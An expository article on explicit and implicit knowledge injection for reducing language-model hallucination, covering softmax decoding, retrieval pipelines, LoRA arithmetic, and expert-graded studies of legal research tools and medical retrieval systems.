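# Explicit and implicit knowledge injection as a remedy for hallucination in language models

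## Why language models get facts wrong, and the ways of supplying them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. In training, it picks up many facts along with grammar and style. It also produces false statements, in the same fluent prose as the true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, and they also use the term for statements that have no support in a text the user supplied.

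Knowledge injection, one family of remedies for hallucination, supplies a trained model with facts that it lacks or recalls poorly. Explicit injection adds the facts to the model's input as readable text. Implicit injection instead uses the facts to influence the choice of each next word, or to change numbers inside the model through further training. How well either works depends a good deal on why the model got the fact wrong.

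### From scores to words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token k with score z_k,

P_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens are in the running: Canberra with a score of 4, Sydney with 3 and Melbourne with 1. Softmax gives them 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Decoding is the procedure that turns such numbers into text. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case this model writes "Sydney" about one time in four. The chosen token joins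 the text and the computation starts again.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a statement is true. The scores come from the prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. A prompt can add to that, up to the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

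### Why facts fail

Language models are less accurate on facts that are rare in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of trivia questions, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To test whether obscure questions were simply harder, they also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which makes a causal link likely. Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose so slowly with size that, by extrapolation, a competitive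 score would require roughly a quadrillion parameters.

Other facts are missing from the training data altogether, because they are newer than the data or were never published. Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, point out that much technical knowledge is kept in confidential datasheets, experimental records and internal reports. A model can't recall these facts, so someone has to supply them.

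Models can also fail to recall facts that their weights do store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and either let it continue or asked a question directly after the text. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the text. Two followed the direction of the original sentence (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately and 11–12% when they could reason first.

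This changes how to read the older result on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. So a frontier model stores most rare facts, and the main problem is recalling them. The study's design widens the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Wikipedia is also the text that developers are most likely to have included in training, so the result may not extend to text such as a hospital's internal protocol. Small models do lack many facts; Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, had failed to store 85% of them at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Whether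 a fact is missing or just not recalled matters for injection, because a passage in the prompt may add a new fact or only help the model recall a stored one.

The remaining cause is guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, which a model can't work out from rules as it can with spelling. The paper shows that after initial training, a model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. It follows, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

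Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases, but most tests discourage it. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune a model to score well on such tests therefore train it to guess.

### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rate

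Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It is a poor measure of hallucination on its own, because a model that abstains loses accuracy without stating anything false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than the newer one but gave wrong answers nearly three times as often.

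OpenAI counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall across professional fields, instead defines its hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. The last two columns below apply these two measures to OpenAI's figures.

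| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong as share of all not right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |

The same answers give an error rate of 26% or a hallucination rate of 33%, depending on the denominator, so comparing percentages from two publications requires checking the denominator of each.

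Accuracy and hallucination can also rise together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. It also attempted more of the questions it could not answer correctly, 72.6% against 63.6%. Per hundred questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. On version 1.1 of the test, released in October with a changed set of questions, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. An injection method that makes a model answer more often may therefore look good on accuracy and bad on hallucination rate.

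Supplying a document introduces another kind of error. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes factual errors, which conflict with the world, from unfaithful output, which departs from the user's text or instructions. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia makes a factual error. In the paper's example of unfaithfulness, a model given a text about how plastic pollution harms marine life answers that the pollution disrupts recycling in cities. Unfaithful output can be true if the model adds a correct detail that the document does not contain. But a model that faithfully repeats an outdated guideline states something false. When a supplied passage disagrees with what the model learned in training, which is called a knowledge conflict, the output may follow either source.

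### The explicit and the implicit form

The terms explicit and implicit come from an early comparison of two ways to "instill" a fact in a model, *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023). The explicit method puts the fact in the prompt. Instead of "Barack Obama is married to", the model receives "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to", and continues from there. The implicit method is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new examples. Here the example is the sentence about Obama's marriage with the name left blank for the model to fill in. After fine-tuning, the model should be able to complete the original prompt without the added fact.

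Fine-tuning costs more, and users of a closed model often cannot do it at all, so Pezeshkpour asked when the explicit form could stand in for it. Both forms change the probabilities that the model gives to the words that might fill the blank, and the experiment measured the size of that change in two ways. One used entropy,

H = −Σ_k P_k log P_k

which is low when one word holds nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. If supplying a fact barely changes the entropy, the model presumably had the fact already. But entropy ignores which word holds the probability. Suppose a model first gives Hillary 70%, Laura 20% and Michelle 10%, and after injection Michelle 70%, Laura 20% and Hillary 10%. The entropy is 0.80 both times (with natural logarithms), although the answer has gone from wrong to right. The other measure, KL divergence, expresses how far one probability distribution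 departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / Q_k)

with P for the probabilities before and Q for those after. In the example it comes to 1.17, so it registers the change. Pezeshkpour checked both measures on facts that the models had learned to differing degrees. KL divergence picked the better-learned fact of a pair 74.5% of the time for BERT and 67.8% for T5, two early Google models, with entropy close behind. The usual method of the time, which looks only at the rank of the correct answer, managed 51.6% and 30.9%.

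Explicit and implicit injection had strongly correlated effects on facts from LAMA, a benchmark of simple relations between things, and the correlation was stronger in T5 than in BERT. Pezeshkpour shows this in scatter plots but gives no coefficient. The two effects differed mostly on relations whose answer is a place or a language, such as a country's capital or official language. Two larger models, InstructGPT and FLAN-T5, showed a similar weakness. About 80% of the cases where the right answer stayed outside their top five predictions, even with the fact in the prompt, concerned places or languages. But about half of the relations in the paper's results for these two models have such answers anyway, so the pattern is weaker than it first looks.

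Pezeshkpour's results are dated, since BERT and T5 have little in common with a current chat assistant. A shift in a model's probabilities also does not guarantee a true answer. The distinction between explicit and implicit injection has held up better than the results, though implicit injection in the wider sense includes methods that Pezeshkpour did not test.

### Four routes

The simplest way to supply facts is to put them in the prompt by hand. For example, a lawyer can paste in a contract and ask about its notice period. This requires no training, and anyone can check which text the model was given. But someone has to know which text is relevant, and the text has to fit in the context window.

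Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, uses a search system to choose the text given to the model. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, write it as y = M(x, R(x, K); θ). The model M, with its weights θ unchanged, produces the answer y from the question x and whatever the retrieval function R finds for x in the collection K. An operator can update the collection without changing the model, but each answer takes longer and its quality depends on the search.

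Decoding methods raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others before a token is chosen, without adding to the prompt or retraining the model. In the example above, adding 1 to the score of Canberra raises the probability of the right answer from 70.5% to 87%. The difficulty is finding a sound basis for deciding which scores to change.

An adapter is a small trainable module added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Developers train it on the new facts, and it then helps compute every score. They can instead fine-tune the model's own weights. Song and colleagues note that fine-tuning adds no computation when the model answers, but that it takes a lot of computation to repeat whenever the facts change and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. Adapters take less computation to train and leave the original weights intact,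 but they can still alter the scores for any prompt, including prompts unrelated to the new facts.

### A retrieval pipeline, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer from its own guidelines, which run to two million tokens, twice the context window of Claude Fable 5.1. The system first splits the guidelines into, say, 5,000 passages of 400 tokens each. To index them, it uses an embedding model, a separate and much smaller network, to turn each passage into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Many systems also keep a keyword index, because drug names and section numbers match better by spelling than by meaning. The system does all this before anyone asks a question, and repeats it for each document that changes.

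The embedding model turns each question into a vector too, and the search returns the 50 passages whose vectors lie closest to it. A slower model reads each passage together with the question, ranks them and keeps the best five. The program inserts those five into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The five passages total 2,000 tokens, a thousandth of the collection. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt.

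Each step can fail. Splitting a document into passages may separate a dose from the name of the drug. The search may miss a passage worded differently from the question, or rank an old guideline above its replacement. Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model may still produce the answer it learned in training. Still, retrieval can greatly improve accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the search succeeds, a model's accuracy depends much less on how often the fact appeared in training, though the search systems did somewhat worse on rare facts.

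### The arithmetic of a small adapter

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 in all, one for every 256 in W. The product BA is the same size as W, so it can be added to W, but it can change W only along eight independent directions. A higher rank allows changes along more directions but makes the adapter larger. At two bytes per number, this adapter takes up 131 kilobytes for each matrix it modifies,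 so an operator can store many adapters and swap them as needed. The operator can instead add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before.

### Where the boundary blurs

Surveys of the field group knowledge injection methods differently. Yadav and colleagues sort them by whether the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters. This separates LoRA from retrieval and from constrained decoding, which rules out any output that breaks a fixed format or vocabulary. Grouping methods by whether the facts appear as text in the prompt would instead put constrained decoding with LoRA. Song and colleagues have no category for decoding, but they have one for prompt optimization, which adds no outside knowledge and only helps the model use what it already has.

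Decoding methods are the hardest to classify. Some need a retrieved passage. Context-aware decoding, for example, compares the model's scores with and without the passage, so it combines explicit text with an implicit adjustment. Others use no outside knowledge, for example by comparing the scores that early and late layers of the same network would give. These methods inject nothing and can only bring out facts the weights already hold, but they may still prevent errors if Calderon and colleagues are right about how much frontier models store and fail to recall.

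The KV cache also makes it harder to separate explicit from implicit knowledge injection. As a model processes text, it stores two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, the keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values carry what it contributes. Ordinarily the model computes the cache from text, and the same text always yields the same cache. But developers can also train the keys and values directly, as they would train weights. The trained cache then takes the place of a document, though it doesn't correspond to any text that a person could read.

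## Retrieval tools in law and medicine, graded by experts

Law and medicine look like good places to use retrieval because both fields keep large collections of vetted documents and expect practitioners to check claims against sources. However, an outdated precedent or a wrong dose can look plausible to anyone but a specialist, so the most informative studies have lawyers and doctors manually review the answers and the documents behind them.

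### What the legal vendors promised

In late 2023 the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (the owner of Westlaw), began selling chat tools that search their legal databases and answer from what they find. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

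Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that none of these companies published evidence, so the team tested three products itself in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's whole collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches a similar collection and appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the team put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

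The team publicly registered its 202 questions before the test so that nobody could suspect it of choosing the ones the tools failed. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exam preparation material. Seventy concerned rules that vary between courts or had recently changed. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote a given opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

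### How the graders scored an answer

Graders first decided whether an answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether its citations supported it. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is correct and grounded. "Yes" with no citation is correct but ungrounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, because the source is real but irrelevant to the claim.

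The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it was correct and grounded, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. This is stricter than the definition behind some of the advertising. If "hallucination-free" only means that every link leads to a real document, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would qualify. Because the scheme requires legal judgment, the team tested how consistently people applied it. A fourth evaluator scored a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with them 85% of the time.

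| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column shows hallucinated answers as a share of hallucinated and accurate answers combined, which changes the ranking. Over all questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it avoided errors mainly by not answering. Nearly half of its complete answers were false or wrongly sourced.

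GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, which suggests that retrieval helped. But GPT-4 also answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters products, and when those products did answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. To make GPT-4's answers comparable with those of the legal tools, the team instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This instruction may also have encouraged guessing, so the benefit of retrieval could be smaller than the difference in hallucination rates.

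Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the percentages do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in daily work, but they do refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem.

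The choice of products led to a dispute. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which it then sold only to law firms, so the first published results covered only the company's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI. One can fairly object that a tool limited to practice guides will do badly on questions about case law, which probably explains why 62% of its answers were incomplete. Magesh and colleagues reply that the company marketed those guides for general legal research. After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters granted access to AI-Assisted Research. That tool had all the case law it needed, and it gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

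### Four causes of a wrong answer

One exchange with Lexis+ AI shows how several failures can combine. The question was "What are some notable opinions written by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten?" No such judge has ever existed, but the tool named a case, *Luther v. Locke*, which a federal court in Virginia decided in 2010.

The error probably began in the search step, which looks for passages that resemble the question. The court order in *Luther v. Locke* was a reasonable match on similarity alone, since it uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and has a plaintiff called William Luther. The model then treated Wilgarten as real and credited him with the opinion. Its summary also mentioned an appeal from "Judge Ellis's decision", which wrongly implies that Ellis wrote the opinion. A third judge, Brinkema, had written it about an earlier ruling by Ellis. The opinion was not notable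 either, since only one unrelated case had ever cited it. The link in the answer did lead to a real case, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense.

All three tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and assign likely causes to each hallucination. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

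| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage found | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Source misread or faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| False premise accepted | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A search can retrieve the wrong passage because legal terms sound alike. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. In other cases, deciding what to search for requires some legal reasoning. Given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence.

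Inapplicable authority is the failure most specific to law. The retrieved passage is on the right subject and the model may report it faithfully, but it comes from the wrong court or statute, or a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI stated that police may search a car for a driver's wallet if the driver can't produce identification, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case in which California's highest court overturned that rule. A similarity search can't detect that an opinion has been overruled, because the opinion and its replacement discuss the same question in nearly the same words.

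Westlaw's search often found useful documents, and the tool's main problem was misreading them. One answer contained the claim that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. Several other answers gave the exact opposite of what the court had decided, including for two US Supreme Court decisions.

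The tools handled questions with false premises better than one might expect. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool often corrected the user, and accuracy was higher on these questions than on any other kind. The Wilgarten answer was an exception.

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw mainly needed a model that interprets its sources more accurately, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4. Progress on inapplicable authority is less certain, because whether a precedent still holds depends on other documents. Publishers track this, and Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag. But Magesh and colleagues noticed that its tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. They suspect that the system added citations in a second pass and left out flagged cases, so the flag may have made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

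### From the tool's answer to the lawyer's work

Lawyers do not normally give clients a tool's raw output, so the error rate of the finished work may be quite different. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, measured errors in finished work in a randomized trial with law students. The trial tested Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts for common tasks, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) with no legal database.

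Each student completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer might receive, such as an email to a client, a legal memo or the analysis of a complaint. According to the university's magazine, Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), every student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in random combinations. The number of students is uncertain. The magazine and the working paper of March 2025 both give 127, but *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a page from Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published trial.

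Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawSites in *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Neither tool helped with drafting a non-disclosure agreement. The students also worked faster, and in the published version of the study, productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the assignments. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), gave students GPT-4, an older model, and found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

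The assignments completed with Vincent AI contained three hallucinations, against 11 with o1-preview. With 127 students doing two assignments in each condition, that is roughly one per 85 assignments with Vincent and one per 23 with o1-preview. The retrieval tool did better, but with counts this small, a few more errors could change the ratio considerably. vLex, Vincent's former owner, claimed in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that the tool hallucinated less than the students did on their own, but the trial's published abstract claims only that it "avoids introducing more hallucinations". vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the trial.

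Students' checking probably accounts for much of the difference between the trial's one hallucination in 85 assignments and the earlier study's 17% to 33%. The trial counted errors in work that a student had read, edited and chosen to submit. Its assignments were also not designed to expose weaknesses in retrieval, so the comparison does not show that the tools improved enormously within a year.

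Fewer hallucinations also did not make the work more accurate overall. LawSites describes the evidence on accuracy as mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to analyze a single complaint that came with the assignment. The students already had the relevant text, so their answers did not depend on a search. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports a similar result from a vendor benchmark the month before, in which legal tools scored higher on answering questions about a document than on any other task.

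Vincent AI and o1-preview also differed in more than retrieval, so the trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval. o1-preview produced deeper legal analysis on three assignments, which Schwarcz and colleagues attribute to its reasoning. They expected combining reasoning and retrieval to work better than either alone.

### Newer products and the courts

The products in these studies have since changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the 2024 test and worded its promise more carefully, as "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. Vincent AI has a new owner, and o1-preview has long had successors. The figures of 17% and 33% are error rates for particular tools in the spring of 2024, not current ones.

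Court records show that serious errors still end up in filings. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a defense lawyer's conduct in *United States v. Farris*. A member of the lawyer's staff had uploaded trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, the successor to the Casetext assistant, and used it to draft an appeal brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. He later conceded that the briefs contained three AI-generated quotations that appear in no legal authority and misrepresented two earlier decisions.

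The court grew suspicious partly because the opening brief's file was still named "CoCounsel Skills Results", according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the judges removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. The law firm Kegler Brown compared the ruling with one issued by another appeals court a few days earlier and found that both courts held lawyers responsible for verifying AI-generated work but differed on how severely to punish those who don't.

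*Farris* shows that a product from a major legal publisher could still lead to invented quotations in 2025, two years after the first promises. Six hours of work on the draft did not remove them, so human review is no guarantee. A single case can't give an error rate, however, and most briefs drafted with such tools never attract a judge's attention.

### Tracing the evidence in medicine

The legal products are closed systems, so outsiders can see which documents they retrieve but not which passages reach the model. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building their own system from components common in published medical research. It searched 23.9 million PubMed articles along with textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and gave the model the 16 best-matching passages. They tested it with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B,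 a small open model from Meta, on 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that an adequate answer needs to contain, with 1,924 across all questions. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgments about which of these facts appeared in the retrieved passages, which passages the model cited, and whether the final answer was true and complete. The doctors who judged the answers did not know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

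The search performed poorly. Only 21.8% of the 16 passages retrieved for each question contained any must-have fact, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts on average, 53.6% for patients' questions and 27.8% for exam questions. Exam questions describe a patient without giving the diagnosis, so a helpful passage may share few words with the question. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that material in its answer.

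The models then used only part of what the search had found. Of the passages they cited, 41.3% were relevant for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama about a quarter. The passages GPT-4o cited covered only 30.6% of the must-have facts, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%. Both models also cited works that were not among the passages, and these made up about a third of Llama's references. The team looked up a sample of these works by hand and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

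With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's decline amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and graders agreed only moderately on what counted as factual, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The study better supports the weaker conclusion that an ordinary medical retrieval system did not make the answers more reliable.

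Kim and colleagues also linked errors in the answers to failures in finding and choosing passages. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were true, against 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% against 95.2%. Retrieval also affected omissions. When the search found the evidence for a must-have fact and the model cited it, the model was more likely to include that fact than it had been without retrieval. When the search missed the evidence, Llama's coverage of such facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. The passages seem to have made Llama less likely to include facts it could state without them, though this comparison can't fully separate their effect from the difficulty of the question.

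### Rewriting the search and filtering the results

The team then tried to fix both weak steps. To improve the search, they had the model first answer the question without any documents, then used that answer and its reasoning as the search query. An answer that names a likely diagnosis resembles the relevant literature more closely than a list of symptoms does. To remove irrelevant passages, the team trained a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments. This filter passed on only those of the top 256 search results that it classified as useful. If there were none, the model answered from its own knowledge.

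They tested this improved system on new material: 2,374 exam-style questions from five benchmarks and 1,278 Clinical Challenges, which are difficult cases published in the JAMA family of medical journals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With rewriting and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
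| Llama-3.1-70B, exam questions | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, exam questions | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.4, exam questions | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JAMA cases | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, JAMA cases | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o, JAMA cases | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4, JAMA cases | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

On the exam questions, filtering alone raised the small Llama model 3.9 points above its score without retrieval, rewriting alone 4.8 points, and the two together 6.6. The improved system beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models. But its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the models got stronger and disappeared for the two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases by five points. The improved system recovered four of those points, so the model still did slightly better without documents, though the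 difference could be due to chance.

This is probably because the strongest models have already learned most of what is in PubMed abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that frontier models have stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on. A relevant passage therefore adds little, while an irrelevant one can still mislead the model, and longer prompts also reduce accuracy. Retrieval can still be useful to strong models in medicine, because hospitals want it mainly for this month's guidelines, their own protocols and the patient's record, none of which a model could have learned in training. Public benchmarks rarely test such material.

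The study also tested the models on 2,019 unpublished dermatology consultations from hospitals in the Yale system. The models were given the notes without the doctor's assessment and listed possible diagnoses. With the improved system, the small Llama model put a documented diagnosis first 10.5 percentage points more often than it did unaided, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so 5.3 points more often. Hospital rules did not allow GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 to be used on these records, so the gains were shown only for weaker models. Dermatologists reviewed the small model's lists for 40 of the patients and found that it had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases. The number was the same with either kind of retrieval and with none.

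Even with the improved system, experts judged 36.3% of the cited passages irrelevant in a sample of JAMA cases. Rewriting also makes the search depend on the model's first guess. In one child's case, that guess was parvovirus B19, so the system searched for parvovirus and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

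Because 31% of the medical questions had no useful passage, it matters a great deal what a model does without one. Ideally it would answer from its own knowledge if it can and otherwise admit that it doesn't know. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this on general-knowledge questions in *Sufficient Context*. They call the context (the supplied text) sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it.

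Sufficiency is a stricter standard than being on the right topic. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the text sufficient. The definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can apply it while a system is running. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test examples, and the team used the model to sort the questions in three larger benchmarks. In one of them, Musique, the questions require combining several facts, and the fixed passages supplied with them were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

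Adding passages made the models answer more questions correctly, but it also made them abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. The models got some of the questions they had previously declined right and others wrong. When the passages didn't contain enough information to answer a question, wrong answers were often more common than abstentions.

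Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. This is plausible because, without a passage, no particular name or number may stand out, and "I don't know" can be the most probable reply. A passage on the same topic supplies a name or number of the right type, which the model can simply repeat. GPT-4o seems to have done this in one of the medical answers, where it gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study in which the subjects had taken 400 mg. That study examined how the body processes the drug, not which dose is safe.

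Having the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient would discard many good answers, since the larger models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. In some cases the model could already answer without the passage, in others the passage supplied one missing step, and in others a guess had a fair chance of being right, as with a yes-or-no question. The team therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right in a simple statistical model that predicts hallucinations. The operator sets a threshold, and the system withholds any answer that falls below it.

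Using the sufficiency label together with the model's confidence raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points over confidence alone, for the same number of questions answered. The gain was over five points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one benchmark when the system answered about 70% of the questions. There was no gain for the small open model Gemma 27B on Musique, because it got so few questions right. Training a model to abstain worked less well. After fine-tuning on examples with the answer "I don't know", the open model Mistral still gave wrong answers more often than it abstained.

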